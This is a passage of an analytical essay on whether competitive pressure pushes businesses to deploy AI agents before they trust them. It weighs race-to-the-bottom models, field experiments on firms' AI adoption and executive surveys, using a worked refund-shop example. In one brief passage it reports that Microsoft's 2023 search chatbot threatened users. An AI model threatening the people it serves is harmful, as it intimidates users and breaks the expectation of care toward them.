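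Much of the support for this view concerns AI developers, whose position differs from that of businesses deploying AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, and the experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual. They were rating races between developers or states, though, so their answers are weak evidence about shops and banks.

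Hendrycks and colleagues give an example closer to the case of a firm adopting AI. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and its chief executive announced that a race had begun. Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. A Microsoft executive had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. This looks like fear of rivals lowering the bar, but the executive was also claiming that mistakes would be easy to fix. That claim implies a low L in the formula, which would justify an early launch even without a rival.

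### Whether customers punish failures

Customers could restore the old bar by reacting strongly enough to mistakes. With w = −20, the bar returns to 0.90 only if the cost of a mistake rises from $90 to $290. That could happen if a botched refund often loses the shop a loyal customer, but it probably won't if most customers complain and then forget about it.

A commenter who admired Critch's essay objected that its stories assume firms always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. The commenter raised other objections too, but thought Critch could deal with most of them by working out the scenarios further. Critch cites policy research which found that races to the top have also happened, and that competition works differently from one industry to another.

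The effect of competition also depends on the kind of failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, because customers notice them. It argues that competition should do little to prevent rare catastrophes, because a company gains no dependable advantage from preventing something that probably won't happen anyway. If firms that adopt AI behave similarly, competition may make them more careful about wrong refunds but less careful about one-in-a-million failures that do enormous damage.

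One reply is that punishment comes too late. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Ford, losing sales to imported cars, set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. Its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and people died before a jury held Ford liable. The case shows that a firm under pressure can sell a dangerous product before it is penalized, but it is weaker evidence that rivals were the cause. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point to the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, where people took fatal risks under little or no competitive pressure.

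A better reply is that customers have less power to punish mistakes as adoption spreads. A customer who leaves shop C over a botched refund needs somewhere better to go. When all five shops use the same agent, there is no better option, so each mistake drives away fewer customers and C lowers its bar again. Critch's story describes a more extreme case, in which automated companies sell their goods so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case that they are harming consumers. Still, a market full of bad agents is also an opportunity for a shop that keeps its staff and advertises the fact. The arguments for a race do not establish whether enough customers would pay extra for that, which depends on the market.

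### Rules that apply to every firm

Hendrycks and colleagues want regulation to hold companies to a common standard, so that careful companies don't have to fear careless ones. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop one person. In the five-shop example, a rule against using any agent below 90% would return w to zero. B, C, D and E would then not want to use the 85% agent, because it loses them money when their rivals aren't using it either.

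Shop A would still gain $1 a case by breaking the rule, and if nobody stopped it, the chain could start again. A regulator would need to watch the firms whose mistakes cost them least. But if a shop that cheats alone also keeps the profit from the customers it attracts, B and perhaps C would have a reason to cheat too. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules can last, because firms have more reason to get around a rule the more value it makes them give up, and countries without the rule may pull ahead.

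## The view that competition can raise or lower the bar

When a shop deploys a refund agent, its rivals may follow to avoid losing customers, or wait to learn from how the agent works out. Competition could therefore lower the bar in some markets and raise it in others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when each should happen. The two firms in their model are developers deciding when to release an AI technology, so not all of their results apply to the businesses that buy it.

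### Two firms and an unproven technology

Each firm has one technology, either safe or unsafe, and two periods in which to sell it. A firm can deploy at once, or run tests during the first period and then decide whether to deploy. The tests never find a fault in a safe technology, but they may miss one in an unsafe technology.

If a firm deploys an unsafe technology, a disaster follows in the same period. The firm pays for part of the damage and society bears the rest. Everyone then knows the technology is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it, which stops the harm. The two technologies also tend to be safe or unsafe together, because developers build AI in similar ways. A firm that deploys first and proves safe keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives.

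For example, suppose a firm with the market to itself earns $100 a period from a safe technology and incurs $100 in liability from an unsafe one. If a second firm also deploys, the two split the profit or the liability. In a single period, a firm on its own would deploy if the technology had at least a 50% chance of being safe. This is the threshold formula with v = 100, L = 100 and w = 0, except that r is now the chance that the technology is safe instead of the share of cases it gets right.

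Choi and colleagues concentrate on technologies below that bar. Above it, the two firms would want to deploy at once even if they could coordinate. Choi and colleagues compare what the firms do as rivals with what would maximise their combined profit. In a race to the bottom, both firms deploy early, although their combined profit would have been higher if neither had.

### When going first pays

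Suppose each technology has a 45% chance of being safe, and testing catches every fault. Deploying early then teaches the firms nothing that they couldn't learn from tests, and a firm that does it alone loses $10 on average ($45 of expected profit minus $55 of expected liability). Together, the firms would do best to wait. But if both technologies turn out to be safe, a firm that went first will have more than half of the market in the second period. The expected gain from going first is

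chance that both are safe × (first firm's share − ½) × $100

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two technologies, the chance that both are safe is about 33%. The outcome then depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps.

| Share the first firm keeps | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $13.05 | Both deploy early |
| 70% | $6.53 | Both deploy early, or both wait |
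| 60% | $3.26 | Both wait |

At 90%, the gain is larger than the $10 loss, so each firm deploys early whatever it expects the other to do. Each makes about $24 over the two periods, but would have made about $29 if both had waited.

At 70%, two outcomes are possible because firms that deploy together also share the first-period loss. Going early costs a firm $10 if its rival waits, but only $5 if its rival deploys too. A gain of $6.53 is therefore enough to make a firm deploy early only if its rival does. With perfect testing, firms always race if the gain from going first exceeds the expected loss, and never race if the gain is less than half that loss.

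Similar technologies make a race more likely, because going first is worth more when the rival's technology is also safe. If the two technologies were unrelated, the chance that both are safe would be only 20%, and the gain at a 90% share would fall to about $8.

### Fear of missing out

Choi and colleagues call the middle case a race driven by the fear of missing out. In a small game that illustrates it, two shops face the same choice of whether to deploy a refund agent. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

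| | The other shop waits | The other shop deploys |
|---|---|---|
| This shop waits | 3 | −1 |
| This shop deploys | 2 | 0 |

If both shops are waiting, neither wants to change, because deploying alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 2. If both have deployed, neither wants to go back, because waiting alone would cut its payoff from 0 to −1. Both outcomes are stable, although both shops prefer the one where they wait.

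The outcome depends on what each shop expects the other to do. If a shop thinks the other will deploy with probability p, waiting is worth 3 − 4p and deploying is worth 2 − 2p, so it should deploy once p is above one half. This can happen even if the agent doesn't improve. A salesperson who convinces each shop that the other is about to launch could lead both to deploy, even if neither had planned to.

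Now suppose that a shop gets 4 instead of 2 from deploying alone. Deploying is then better whether the other shop waits (4 against 3) or deploys (0 against −1). The only equilibrium left is the race, in which both shops deploy and get 0, though they know they could each have had 3 if both had waited.

In the first game, the shops could avoid the race by finding out that neither wants to launch. This doesn't help in the second game, where a shop does better by deploying even if it is certain its rival will wait. Avoiding that race requires changing the payoffs, such as by adding a penalty for deploying too soon. The two races look the same from outside, since managers in both would truthfully say they deployed because of a rival.

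Choi and colleagues quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who said in 2023 that fear of missing out made people want to be "in generative AI for generative AI's sake." Google Cloud sells AI to other businesses, so Kurian was probably talking about buyers. We can't tell from his remark which of the two games the buyers were playing.

### When each firm wants the other to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow, at least from their own point of view. Suppose the two technologies are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 40% chance of being safe. Tests catch 80% of faults, and a firm that goes first keeps 60% of the market. The expected profits over both periods are now:

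| | The other firm waits | The other firm deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| This firm waits | $9.20 | $16 |
| This firm deploys early | $4 | $10 |

A firm that waits while its rival deploys learns for certain whether its own technology is safe, and the rival takes the risk. Each firm would therefore rather go second. A firm earns $4 if it goes first and $9.20 if both wait, so both wait and earn $18.40 between them. They would have earned $20 between them if one or both had deployed early.

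A firm may also wait because it hopes its rival will fail. If the technologies are unrelated, the firm learns nothing about its own product from a rival's disaster, but the disaster removes the rival from the market. Choi and colleagues find that this can keep both firms waiting when the advantage of going first is small.

Even if waiting costs the two firms money, it may be good for everyone else. If a disaster would do enough damage to outsiders, and the two periods count equally, society is better off when neither firm deploys early.

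### How the outcome changes with risk

Choi and colleagues then allow for imperfect tests and partly related technologies, while keeping liability equal to profit and weighting both periods equally. If λ is the chance that a technology is unsafe, the market is in the race regime when the first firm's share exceeds λ/(2 − 2λ).

| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Share needed for the race regime |
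|---|---|
| 55% | More than 61% |
| 60% | More than 75% |
| 65% | More than 93% |
| 67% or higher | No share is large enough |

With a smaller share, or a risk between about 67% and 73%, the problem is too little early deployment. Above about 73%, competition makes no difference, because the firms would wait even if they could coordinate. In this model, races are a problem with moderately risky technologies, because a large share of the later market isn't worth the expected liability if a technology is very likely to fail.

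Each regime's problem arises for only some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. Choi and colleagues assume here that when two outcomes are stable, the firms end up in the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can produce races in the second regime too, and even between firms with unrelated technologies.

Better testing doesn't reliably prevent a race. It gives the firms less to learn from deploying early, so waiting is more likely to maximise their combined profit. But a firm that goes first still wins a larger share of the market, and if that share is large enough, more accurate tests make a race more likely.

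The model also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that races end once firms pay for the harm they cause. Choi and colleagues find that the right liability for a single firm depends on how much of the benefit it keeps. If a safe technology is worth $100 to the firm and another $100 to its customers, the firm should pay half of the damage, because paying all of it would make the firm too cautious. Liability at this level aligns the two firms' combined interest with society's, but they can still race against each other. In the example where the first firm keeps 90% of the market, raising each firm's liability from $100 to $140 would end the race, because the expected loss from deploying early would rise to $32, and even half of that exceeds the $13 gain.

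### From developers to the firms that buy from them

Several of the assumptions fit firms that adopt AI. A shop doesn't know how its agent will perform until customers use it, it can run a trial first, and it often pays for only part of the harm the agent causes. Its agent may also be similar to its rivals' agents. Choi and colleagues warn that if organisations in finance or healthcare rely on a small number of AI systems, one fault could disrupt many of them at once. Two shops that build on the same model could likewise share a fault, although their refund policies, software and safeguards still differ. A rival's trouble with lost parcels might therefore be a useful warning, but its trouble with gift cards might come from its own accounting system.

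The advantage of going first is harder to apply to businesses that deploy AI. Choi and colleagues explain it mostly by things developers have: user data that improves the model, AI that speeds up work on the next model, and training costs that few companies can afford. They also mention that users find it hard to switch once a system has learned their habits. That could apply to a bank whose AI assistant knows a customer's finances, but it hardly applies to the refund shop, whose customers can buy elsewhere one week and come back the next.

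But the shop has sales to lose while it waits, unlike a developer in the model, so it can have a reason to deploy early even if going first brings no lasting advantage. Its existing business can also be a reason to wait, since it may win customers from a rival whose agent fails, even if its own agent would have failed in the same way.

Firms that adopt AI probably learn from rivals more slowly than in the model, where everyone sees a disaster. A shop can't see how many wrong refunds its rival pays, and may learn only whether the rival keeps its AI agent. Even that can mislead, since a rival under pressure may keep an agent that loses money.

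In the model, a firm also loses nothing by withdrawing the technology once it knows the technology is unsafe. A shop that has dismissed its refund staff can't go back so easily. An agent that gets 85% of refunds right is also neither safe nor unsafe in the model's sense. The model fits better where the main worry is a single serious fault, such as one that might expose customers' bank details.

### What pushes the bar back up

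The threshold formula can include learning as part of the payoff from waiting. With v = 10 and L = 90, losing $20 of business per case brought the shop's bar down from 0.90 to 0.70. Now suppose that what the shop learns from watching its rival is worth $15 per case. The payoff from waiting becomes w = −20 + 15 = −5, and

r* = (90 − 5) / (10 + 90) = 0.85

A shop with an agent that is right 80% of the time would have deployed it at the lower bar. It now waits.

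The $15 must be the value of learning before deploying instead of afterwards. If the shop could switch its agent off at no cost, it might learn just as much from its own trial. Deploying would then also be worth $15 more, and the bar would return to 0.70. But if the shop has to dismiss its staff to deploy, it can use only what it learned beforehand. Watching a rival therefore raises the bar most where deployment is hardest to undo.

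Customers who leave after failures can raise the cost of a mistake to $290, which brings the bar back to 0.90, and learning adds to this effect.

| Situation | L | w | The bar, r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival uses AI | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A rival takes business | 90 | −20 | 0.70 |
| The shop also learns from the rival's trial | 90 | −5 | 0.85 |
| A rival takes business, and customers leave after failures | 290 | −20 | 0.90 |
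| All three | 290 | −5 | 0.95 |

In the last row, competition makes the shop stricter than it would be without a rival. Learning alone could have the same effect if it were worth more than the $20 of lost business.

The balance may also shift over time. A shop probably learns a lot from the first rival's trial and very little from the tenth, but each new rival may take more of its business. The shop could then raise its bar when the first rival deploys and lower it after learning what it can from these trials. If so, caution in a technology's early months would be weak evidence that businesses will stay cautious.

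### Other models of when to adopt

Economists studied races to adopt technology long before AI. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes a choice between adopting early, which wins profit from a rival, and adopting later, which may cost less. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that when two firms can each try to adopt before the other, the threat of being preempted leaves the first adopter no better off than the second. But if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late together. Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about small first-mover advantages, but add the possibility that the technology is unsafe and that a rival's experience reveals the danger.

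Two more recent models examine how quickly society should adopt AI, but they differ in how people find out that it is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that the dangers become clearer with time, however many firms use the technology. Some users may be unable to give it up later, so gradual adoption is best. An illustrative calculation assumes a 20% chance that AI proves disastrous and that half of the sectors using it would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years, or almost 60 if AI improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, and they may adopt the most dangerous uses first if they bear little of the harm.

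There are no rivals within a sector in that model, so all of this can happen without any competition.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that some harms can be discovered only through use. Suppose AI brings society a benefit of 10 a year, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 30 a year. Using it for one year produces an average net loss of 2. After that year, society knows whether AI is harmful and keeps it only if it isn't, which is worth 6 on average in the second year. Early adoption is therefore worthwhile overall if people can reverse it. If they can't, knowing about the harm is less useful and the case for caution is stronger.

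Gans writes about a planner who considers everyone's gains, whereas a business considers mostly its own. If real-world trials are as useful as Gans suggests, the first shop to deploy a refund agent gives its rivals valuable information. Competition could then lead to too few early trials, as in Choi and colleagues' second regime, while still pushing later shops to accept too many mistakes.

### A race over jobs

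*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competition among firms that adopt AI. The firms replace workers with AI to save money, but those workers are also customers. When they lose income they spend less, and all the firms in the sector share the loss in sales.

Suppose a sector has five firms, and each firm that automates a task saves $30 but reduces spending in the sector by $40. If only one automates, it bears a fifth of the lost spending, or $8, so it gains $22. If all five automate, each saves $30 but loses $40, so each ends up $10 worse off.

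This has the same structure as the second small game, because automating is better for each firm whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that firms can't solve the problem by talking to each other, though they might if it were only a lack of coordination. They find that the problem gets worse as the number of competitors grows, since each firm then bears a smaller part of the lost spending. A firm with no competitors would bear all of it and would not automate too much. They propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on others.

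In the main version of this model, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so reliability plays no part. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more than a person, the firms automate even further beyond what is best for them as a group, because each tries to take customers from the others, though none succeeds. Competition could therefore lead firms into harmful automation even if their AI never made a mistake. The refund shop would then have dismissed too many people, but its bar could still be 0.90.

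## Whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do

In models of a race, firms respond to what their rivals do. Adoption figures alone can't show whether real firms do this, because rivals often adopt together for reasons unrelated to each other's choices, such as a cheaper AI model or an industry-wide staff shortage. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they tell some firms, chosen at random, how many of their competitors use AI. They compare those firms' plans with the plans of firms that weren't told.

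### Robots, but not AI, in Italy

In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms with at least 20 employees. In early 2025, each firm guessed what share of firms in its own sector and size class used AI or robots. Half of the firms then learned the actual share, as measured in the previous year's survey. All the firms then predicted how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and stated their own plans.

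The average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since the official figure also counted firms that were only experimenting or that planned to adopt by the end of 2024. Still, a manager's fear of falling behind depends on how far ahead they think their rivals are, and most of these managers underestimated how much their rivals had done.

Hearing the true figure raised the share of rivals that firms expected to adopt by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. The share of firms planning to use robots themselves rose by 6.7 points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. The share planning to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data, rose by 2.1 points, and the share planning to use generative AI, which produces text or images, fell by 0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most, the share planning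 to use robots rose by 11.2 points, but there was still no clear increase in plans to use AI.

Among the firms that were given no information, those that expected more of their rivals to adopt were also more likely to plan on using robots and both kinds of AI. The experiment supported the idea that rivals drive adoption for robots but not for AI, so the correlation alone could have misled a researcher about AI.

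Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may react more to rivals' robots than to their AI because rivals who have robots tend to use them extensively, whereas many firms are still only trying AI out. If so, firms are more cautious about copying others when a technology is new. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's model assumes the opposite, that pressure to copy others grows when a technology's value is unclear.

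The robotics result has weaknesses too. The team registered the trial in June 2025, after analysing the first answers (Cullen, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, 2025). The 6.7-point rise has a p-value of 0.029, which would not count as significant after a strict correction for testing three technologies. About 95% of firms could change their guess after seeing the right answer, and some did. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced the guesses with predictions based on each firm's characteristics, which made their more detailed estimates noisier.

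### AI investment in twelve countries

*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment about AI alone, which was part of a European Central Bank survey for the last quarter of 2025. Senior executives at 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Their guesses were too low by 14 percentage points for their own country and 7 for the other three. The researchers then told half of the firms the true figures.

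The informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, compared with 8.33% among the rest. The informed firms' share was more than a fifth higher, and chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference.

Firms heard the domestic and foreign figures together, so this comparison can't show which mattered. Baumann and colleagues separated the two with a two-stage estimate, which uses the fact that some firms' guesses were further off than others. Suppose two firms both think that 20% of their domestic rivals have invested in AI, and only one is told the true figure, 30%. That firm then expects the share of rivals investing in AI in the coming year to be 8 points higher than the other firm does, and it plans to put 6 points more of its own investment into AI. Each extra point in the expected share of rivals has therefore raised the planned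 AI share of its own investment by 6/8, or 0.75 points.

The actual estimate applies the same logic to all the firms together. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its domestic rivals' investment, learning the true figure raised its forecast of that investment by about 0.26 points and its own planned AI share by about 0.14 points. Dividing 0.14 by 0.26 gives 0.54, and adjusting for what the firm learned about foreign rivals brings the estimate to 0.57. The estimate for foreign rivals was −0.22, which is not significantly different from zero.

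The figure of 0.57 means that a firm that comes to expect 30% of its domestic rivals to invest in AI, instead of 20%, plans to raise AI's share of its own investment by 5.7 percentage points. It doesn't measure how much more likely the firm is to start using AI.

An executive who has just heard that rivals are investing might also name a higher figure to avoid seeming behind. But that motive would probably have made executives react to the foreign figure too. The method gives the most weight to firms whose guesses were furthest off, so the effect may be smaller for firms that already follow their rivals closely.

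### Why the AI results differ

| | Cullen and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February to May 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
| Firms | Italian, at least 20 employees | Twelve countries, more than half with fewer than 15 employees |
| What informed firms heard | Share of rivals using or planning to use AI or robots | Share of rivals that had invested in AI |
| What the firms reported | Whether they plan to use AI by 2027 | Share of their investment planned for AI |
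| Effect on AI plans | No significant effect | Up 1.8 points |

The experiments' results may differ largely because they measured different outcomes. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether news of domestic rivals made firms more likely to invest in AI at all, and found no significant effect. About three quarters of firms already planned some AI investment, which left little room for an increase. The European experiment therefore shows that news about rivals makes firms plan to spend more on AI, but neither experiment shows that such news leads more firms to adopt it.

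The Italian experiment may also have missed a real effect. Its 90% confidence intervals reach 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, so the true effect on AI could be about as large as the measured effect on robots.

The information firms received also differed. Larger Italian firms in metals and engineering heard that 59% of their rivals used AI or robots or planned to. In that sector, 46% of firms already had robots, so a manager could reasonably have taken the figure as news about robots. The later date of the European experiment might matter too, because AI use among Italian firms rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, a rival's investment in AI may have looked less like a trial. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

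### Fear of rivals or learning from them

In both experiments, firms responded to rivals, at least for some technologies. But the estimates combine the effect of competition, which reduces how much trust a firm requires before it deploys AI, with the effect of learning from rivals, which doesn't.

To separate learning from competition, both teams compared markets by concentration. A monopolist can learn from firms elsewhere but has no rivals to fear, so they expected the competition effect to be stronger in less concentrated markets, where sales are spread over more firms. For robots in Italy, however, each extra point of expected adoption by rivals raised firms' own plans more in concentrated markets (0.73 points) than in less concentrated ones (0.57). The effect was larger for firms with small market shares than for those with large shares (0.93 against 0.36), which arguably fits competition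 better. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part, since firms responded even in concentrated markets.

In Europe, domestic rivals had a larger effect on firms' AI investment in less concentrated markets, as expected if competition drives adoption. However, the way this effect was estimated makes the finding much less convincing.

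| Effect of hearing the true domestic figure, per point of underestimation | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| On the firm's forecast of domestic rivals | 0.171 | 0.331 |
| On the firm's own planned AI share | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| Resulting two-stage estimate | 0.803 | 0.418 |

Firms in more and less concentrated markets changed their own plans by almost the same amount. The final estimate divides that change by the change in firms' forecasts, so it is nearly twice as large in less concentrated markets, where firms revised their forecasts only half as much. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on forecasts in those markets was also too weak to give a reliable estimate. The two experiments found opposite effects of concentration, but neither result is strong enough for the disagreement to matter much.

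Market concentration may also be a poor measure of how much a firm fears its rivals. The race in Choi and colleagues' model needs only two firms. In a town with two shops, each loses customers to the other, so if one deploys an AI agent, the other might worry more than any single shop would in a city with fifty.

The gap between domestic and foreign rivals could also reflect either competition or learning. Domestic rivals compete for the same customers, but they also work under the same laws and in the same language, so they are a better guide to whether AI would suit the firm.

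An experiment in Germany gives some more direct evidence. The trial's registration, Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), describes a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would hear nothing, another would hear about studies that found productivity gains from generative AI, and the last would hear how many firms in its industry had adopted AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that the information raised firms' beliefs about how productive AI could be, as the learning channel predicts.

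News of competitors' adoption also seems to have affected firms through both competition and learning. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, which looks like a response to competition. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their business. If they had mainly feared losing customers, they should have become more pessimistic, so they may have taken their rivals' adoption as a sign of what AI could do for them.

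Menkhoff also followed the firms for a year, which makes this stronger evidence about behaviour than the Italian and European experiments. Among firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, those whose beliefs had risen were more likely to be using AI a year later. The information raised firms' expectations of AI but did not make them less uncertain about its benefits. That is compatible with firms deploying AI before they trust it, but uncertainty about productivity is different from doubt about whether a system makes too many mistakes.

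### Managers who can slow adoption

Even if executives want to keep up with rivals, the managers below them may not cooperate. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 managers in the US and UK one of three short videos. The videos presented neutral facts about AI companies, evidence that AI raises productivity, or evidence that AI may displace workers.

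The video about displaced workers reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI, and to argue for it inside their firms, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, perhaps because more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI. However, it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

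None of the videos mentioned competitors, so the experiment can't show whether fear of rivals would overcome this reluctance. The managers also answered minutes after watching, and the effect may fade. But the result fits Menkhoff's finding that beliefs led to adoption where the respondent had the authority to act on them.

Managers' reluctance could slow a race without providing the market check. The video made managers see more risks in AI, but it was about jobs. A manager who holds back an AI refund agent to protect the refund staff has no reason to prefer a more reliable one, since that would threaten the staff's jobs even more. The developer would lose a sale without learning how reliable its system needs to be.

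### What higher spending says about the bar

These experiments measured firms' plans to adopt AI or invest in it and, in Germany, later adoption. None measured how reliable AI had to be before a firm would use it. Any of these measures could rise without firms accepting less reliable AI.

A refund shop might double its AI budget after hearing about its rivals because it now has a higher opinion of AI agents, because it fears losing customers, or because it wants to pay for more testing and review. Only the fear of losing customers would lead it to require less trust in agents before deploying them, but a survey would record the same budget increase in all three cases.

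Much of the extra money could also go to trials and minor tasks. According to an ECB analysis of the same European survey, around 70% of euro area firms use some AI, but only 7% describe their use as significant.

The survey also asked firms that used little or no AI what was holding them back. Distrust of AI's output was one of the possible answers, but Baumann and colleagues report that firms most often said they didn't see how AI would be useful or that they lacked the skills. Some may have thought AI useless because it makes mistakes. Still, many of the firms that stay away from AI seem to have other reasons, which counts against the idea that buyers are waiting for AI to become reliable.

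### An experiment that would measure the bar

A direct test would have to separate what a firm believes about an agent from what it requires of one. Researchers could recruit online shops that are considering an agent for refunds, test the agent on several hundred of each shop's past cases, and keep the results sealed at first.

Before seeing the agent's measured accuracy, each manager would state the lowest accuracy at which the shop would deploy it, with the same safeguards and spending limits for every shop. The shop would get a subsidised trial with real customers only if the agent's measured accuracy met that figure. A manager who named too low a figure could end up with an agent the shop didn't want, and one who named too high a figure could miss a good one. News about rivals might still change a manager's guess about how accurate the agent is, but that guess would no longer affect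 the answer.

The researchers would assign the shops at random to three groups:

| What the shop hears before stating its bar | What a lower bar in this group would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other shops | This group is the comparison |
| How many of its direct competitors use such an agent | Fear of losing business, if the next group's bar doesn't fall |
| How many similar shops use one in a market it doesn't serve | Imitation, or a belief that the agent is worth more |

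Managers would also estimate what a correct refund is worth, what a mistake costs and how much business they would lose by waiting. If a correct refund is worth $10 (v) and a mistake costs $90 (L), a fall in the bar from 0.90 to 0.85 implies that the manager expects waiting to cost $5 a case. Fear of rivals would be a convincing explanation if managers' own estimates of lost business were close to that figure, but not if the bar fell because they now valued each correct refund more.

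The experiment could also test whether competition sometimes makes shops set a higher standard for AI before they deploy it. Researchers could promise some shops a report, six months later, on how well their competitors' agents had performed. Those shops would have more to gain from waiting, so they should set a higher standard than shops given the same figures without the promise.

If managers' bars typically differ from the average by about 10 points, comparing two groups of around 175 shops each would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. That is far fewer firms than took part in the Italian or European experiments, but more shops would be needed because those that compete with each other would have to be in the same group. Shops would also be harder to recruit, because each would have to hand over its records and accept a real trial instead of answering a few questions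 by phone.

The researchers would then need to follow the shops for at least a year and count the mistakes that reach customers. They would also need to record any change in safeguards, since a manager who set a high standard might later drop human review to keep up with a rival.

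## Whether executives approve AI they do not trust

Until someone runs an experiment like that, surveys of managers are the most direct evidence on how far firms trust the AI they deploy. If fear of rivals had led a firm to deploy AI before trusting it, its managers would feel pressure to keep up, doubt that the AI was reliable, and still let it act where mistakes do real damage. Most surveys cover only one or two of these points. Almost all the sponsors sell AI, advice on using it, or software for controlling it, so they gain when managers believe that everyone else is moving ahead or that everyone has a problem the sponsor can fix.

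### Pressure to keep up

IBM, which sells AI and consulting, surveyed 2,000 CEOs in 33 countries for its annual CEO study (IBM, 2025). It found that 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. Only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. So at least 27% said they invest early under this pressure but did not endorse being "fast and wrong".

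That is not a contradiction, because executives can be unsure what a technology is worth without doubting that it works. Suppose the refund shop thinks each correct refund is equally likely to save it $5 or $15. Its bar is still 0.90, as it would be if the shop knew the saving was $10, because the threshold formula uses only the average. The shop also has a good reason to pay for a small trial to find out which figure is right. And IBM's statement was about "some technologies", which need not include AI. The 64% figure is good evidence that fear of rivals makes firms more willing to spend, but weak evidence that firms accept more mistakes.

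Some of the 2024 answers come closer to describing a lower bar for approving AI. IBM (2024) interviewed 3,000 CEOs, and 62% said they would take more risk than their competitors to keep their edge. About automation, 67% said the productivity gains were so great that they had to accept significant risk to stay competitive. That answer combines productivity and competition as reasons for taking risks, though, and large gains would justify some extra risk even for a firm with no competitors. At the time, 71% of the CEOs had also got no further than piloting and experimenting with generative AI.

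In 2024, 51% of executives surveyed said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest before the value was clear. That share rose to 64% a year later, which may reflect growing pressure, but the two samples differed in size and in the industries they covered. IBM (2026), which announced the next edition, gave no new figure for this statement or for "fast and wrong", so it is unclear whether the pressure has kept growing.

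IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) suggests that CEOs have become more comfortable with AI. It reports that 64% of CEOs are comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, and contrasts this with 2025, when 62% said generative AI was too risky for their core business functions. But the same cautious CEO could give both answers, because a CEO who reads an AI forecast before choosing a strategy still makes the choice.

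The share of CEOs who report this pressure depends heavily on the survey question. For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 640 CEOs which statement best described how they felt about investing in AI. In the UK, 26% said they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23% in the US and 3% in India. In every region, far more said they were confident that AI would pay off. BCG's CEOs had to pick one description, whereas IBM's could report a fear of falling behind even if they had stronger reasons to invest. Fear of rivals seems to be a common motive but rarely the main one.

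BCG also describes about 70% of CEOs as "pragmatists", who invest only when they see evident value and low risk. But BCG sorted the CEOs into types by their AI spending, staff training, hours spent learning about AI, state of mind and confidence that AI would pay off, none of which measures how much risk a CEO will accept. The 70% figure is therefore not strong evidence that businesses refuse AI they cannot rely on.

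*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged "competitive dynamics" as an AI risk. About a third of the 100 largest acknowledged no AI risk. The study's funding came from a bank rather than a seller of AI, and its findings don't depend on what executives tell pollsters. But it defines competitive dynamics as AI developers and states racing at the expense of safety, which a shop or an insurer could reasonably leave out of its documents. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it.

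### Boards that want to move faster

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports that 61% of CEOs said their boards were rushing AI transformation. It covers 351 CEOs and 274 directors, all from companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. One director wanted the CEO to push the organisation "to be more aggressive in looking for opportunities", while another warned CEOs not to "get pressured into the perception that you're falling behind".

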